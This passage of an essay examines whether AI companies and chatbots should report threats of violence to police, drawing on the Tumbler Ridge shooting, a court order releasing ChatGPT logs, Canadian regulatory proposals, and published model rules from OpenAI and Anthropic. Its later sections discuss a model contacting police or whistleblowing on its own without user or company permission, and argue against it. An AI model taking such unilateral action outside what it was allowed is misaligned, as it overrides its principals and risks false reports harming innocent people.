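The messages should soon help to settle this. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that OpenAI had refused to give the chat history to British Columbia, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. OpenAI also went to court in October to challenge a request for documents from the province's privacy commissioner. On 3 December, the U.S. federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown sufficient reason to keep the logs secret. The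 Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives. Her ruling concerns secrecy and does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. People who read the logs will also know that a shooting followed, which the reviewers did not know in June.

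### Privacy and who sets the threshold

OpenAI said it was cautious because "over-enforcement" could hurt young people, for example if police turned up unannounced at their door. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) call this concern "not entirely unreasonable" and partly share it. A law that made companies report flagged conversations would require them to monitor private exchanges on a huge scale, which Owen and Hayes think fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Such a law would also rely on reporting, a last resort, when safer design might have kept the danger from growing.

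But Owen and Hayes want an independent regulator, rather than each company alone, to set conditions and thresholds in public. The regulator would also require companies to assess the risks of their products and publish plans for reducing them. Eby also objected to companies choosing their own thresholds, particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet them, and called for one minimum standard across Canada.

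Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. The comparison with banks is a good argument about who should set the rules but a weaker one for calling the police, because a report about a bank transfer does not normally send armed police to the customer's home the same day. In February, Canadian officials considered something closer to the banking model, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone contacted the police. Their review would add a fourth stage to the three in OpenAI's process. The experts could also see reports from several companies, and so might notice a user whom each company had found only slightly worrying.

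By February the federal government was drafting bills on privacy and online harms, but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Ministers said they would legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices quickly. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner offered to work on a bill, as long as it did not undermine free speech online. Giansante wrote in May that no clear legal framework yet required AI companies to alert the authorities. In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still urging federal ministers to amend the Criminal Code.

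Justice Clark feared that a duty to warn would drive patients away from treatment, and a similar concern applies to chatbots. A ChatGPT user who fears the police can switch to another chatbot within a minute, or run a freely available model at home, where no company can read the messages. A strict duty on the large companies could therefore make the most dangerous users harder to detect. But someone who gives up ChatGPT does not lose treatment by a trained professional, so the loss to them and the people around them may be smaller.

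Measures short of calling the police would ease some of this conflict. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it shuts down a teenager's account over violence. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone is fixating on hurting another person, and may pause the account if this keeps happening. A message to a parent burdens a harmless teenager much less than a police visit does, so the company can justify it on weaker evidence. But it reaches only families who have linked their accounts, and a parent may be the person in danger.

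OpenAI has treated threats of self-harm differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that the company's 2025 policy was not to refer these cases to the police automatically, out of respect for users' privacy. Mill would have recognised the distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others, but he made an exception for people who were not thinking clearly, which includes many suicidal users. A better reason for the policy may be that a helpline or a trusted friend can often help a suicidal person more than a police officer can.

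### Whether the model itself should step in

OpenAI's employees decide whether to call the police. A chatbot that could send email or place calls might be able to contact them on its own during the conversation, and the companies that build such systems have written rules about this.

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it told the models to try to prevent imminent harm when they came across evidence of it, mainly by giving safety advice suited to the situation. It told them not to accuse or threaten the user, actively look for signs of danger, or act outside the conversation without the user's explicit confirmation. It also told them not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

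Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm, and sets many limits on intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. Even the constitution's absolute rules restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude must never help anyone carry out an attack with a biological weapon but does not have to do whatever it takes to stop one. Philippa Foot's view that negative duties not to harm people are generally stricter than positive duties to help them would support this difference. Anthropic does require Claude to point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business using it has instructed otherwise.

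Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, once it had tried everything else. For now it asks Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because it thinks that Claude's judgement is not good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious damage, and that society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. More generally, it notes that Claude often has little context, cannot always check what it is told or consult a colleague, and may be the target of someone trying to trick it into a harmful intervention.

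Anyone who wanted armed officers to visit an enemy's house could type threats in that person's name, which is a serious problem for police reports. Scale is another problem. If a model held a billion conversations a day and wrongly called the police in one of every million, it would make 1,000 false reports a day. Every copy of a model also shares the same weaknesses, so one flaw can cause mistakes in many conversations at once, while a careless therapist's mistakes are limited to that therapist's patients.

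These are good reasons to keep a model from calling the police by itself, but much weaker reasons to keep it from asking the user a question. When a user mentions wanting to hurt someone, the model can ask what they mean during the conversation, while a reviewer only reads the transcript later. The model can also urge the user to talk to someone, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. A novelist would lose a few seconds answering the question, and the answer would give reviewers some of the context they now lack.

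A company that forbids its models to report danger takes on more responsibility for reporting it. This ban is reasonable only if employees read the most worrying conversations, have a clear threshold for acting on them, and can reach the right police force quickly. At the ministers' request, OpenAI agreed in February to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
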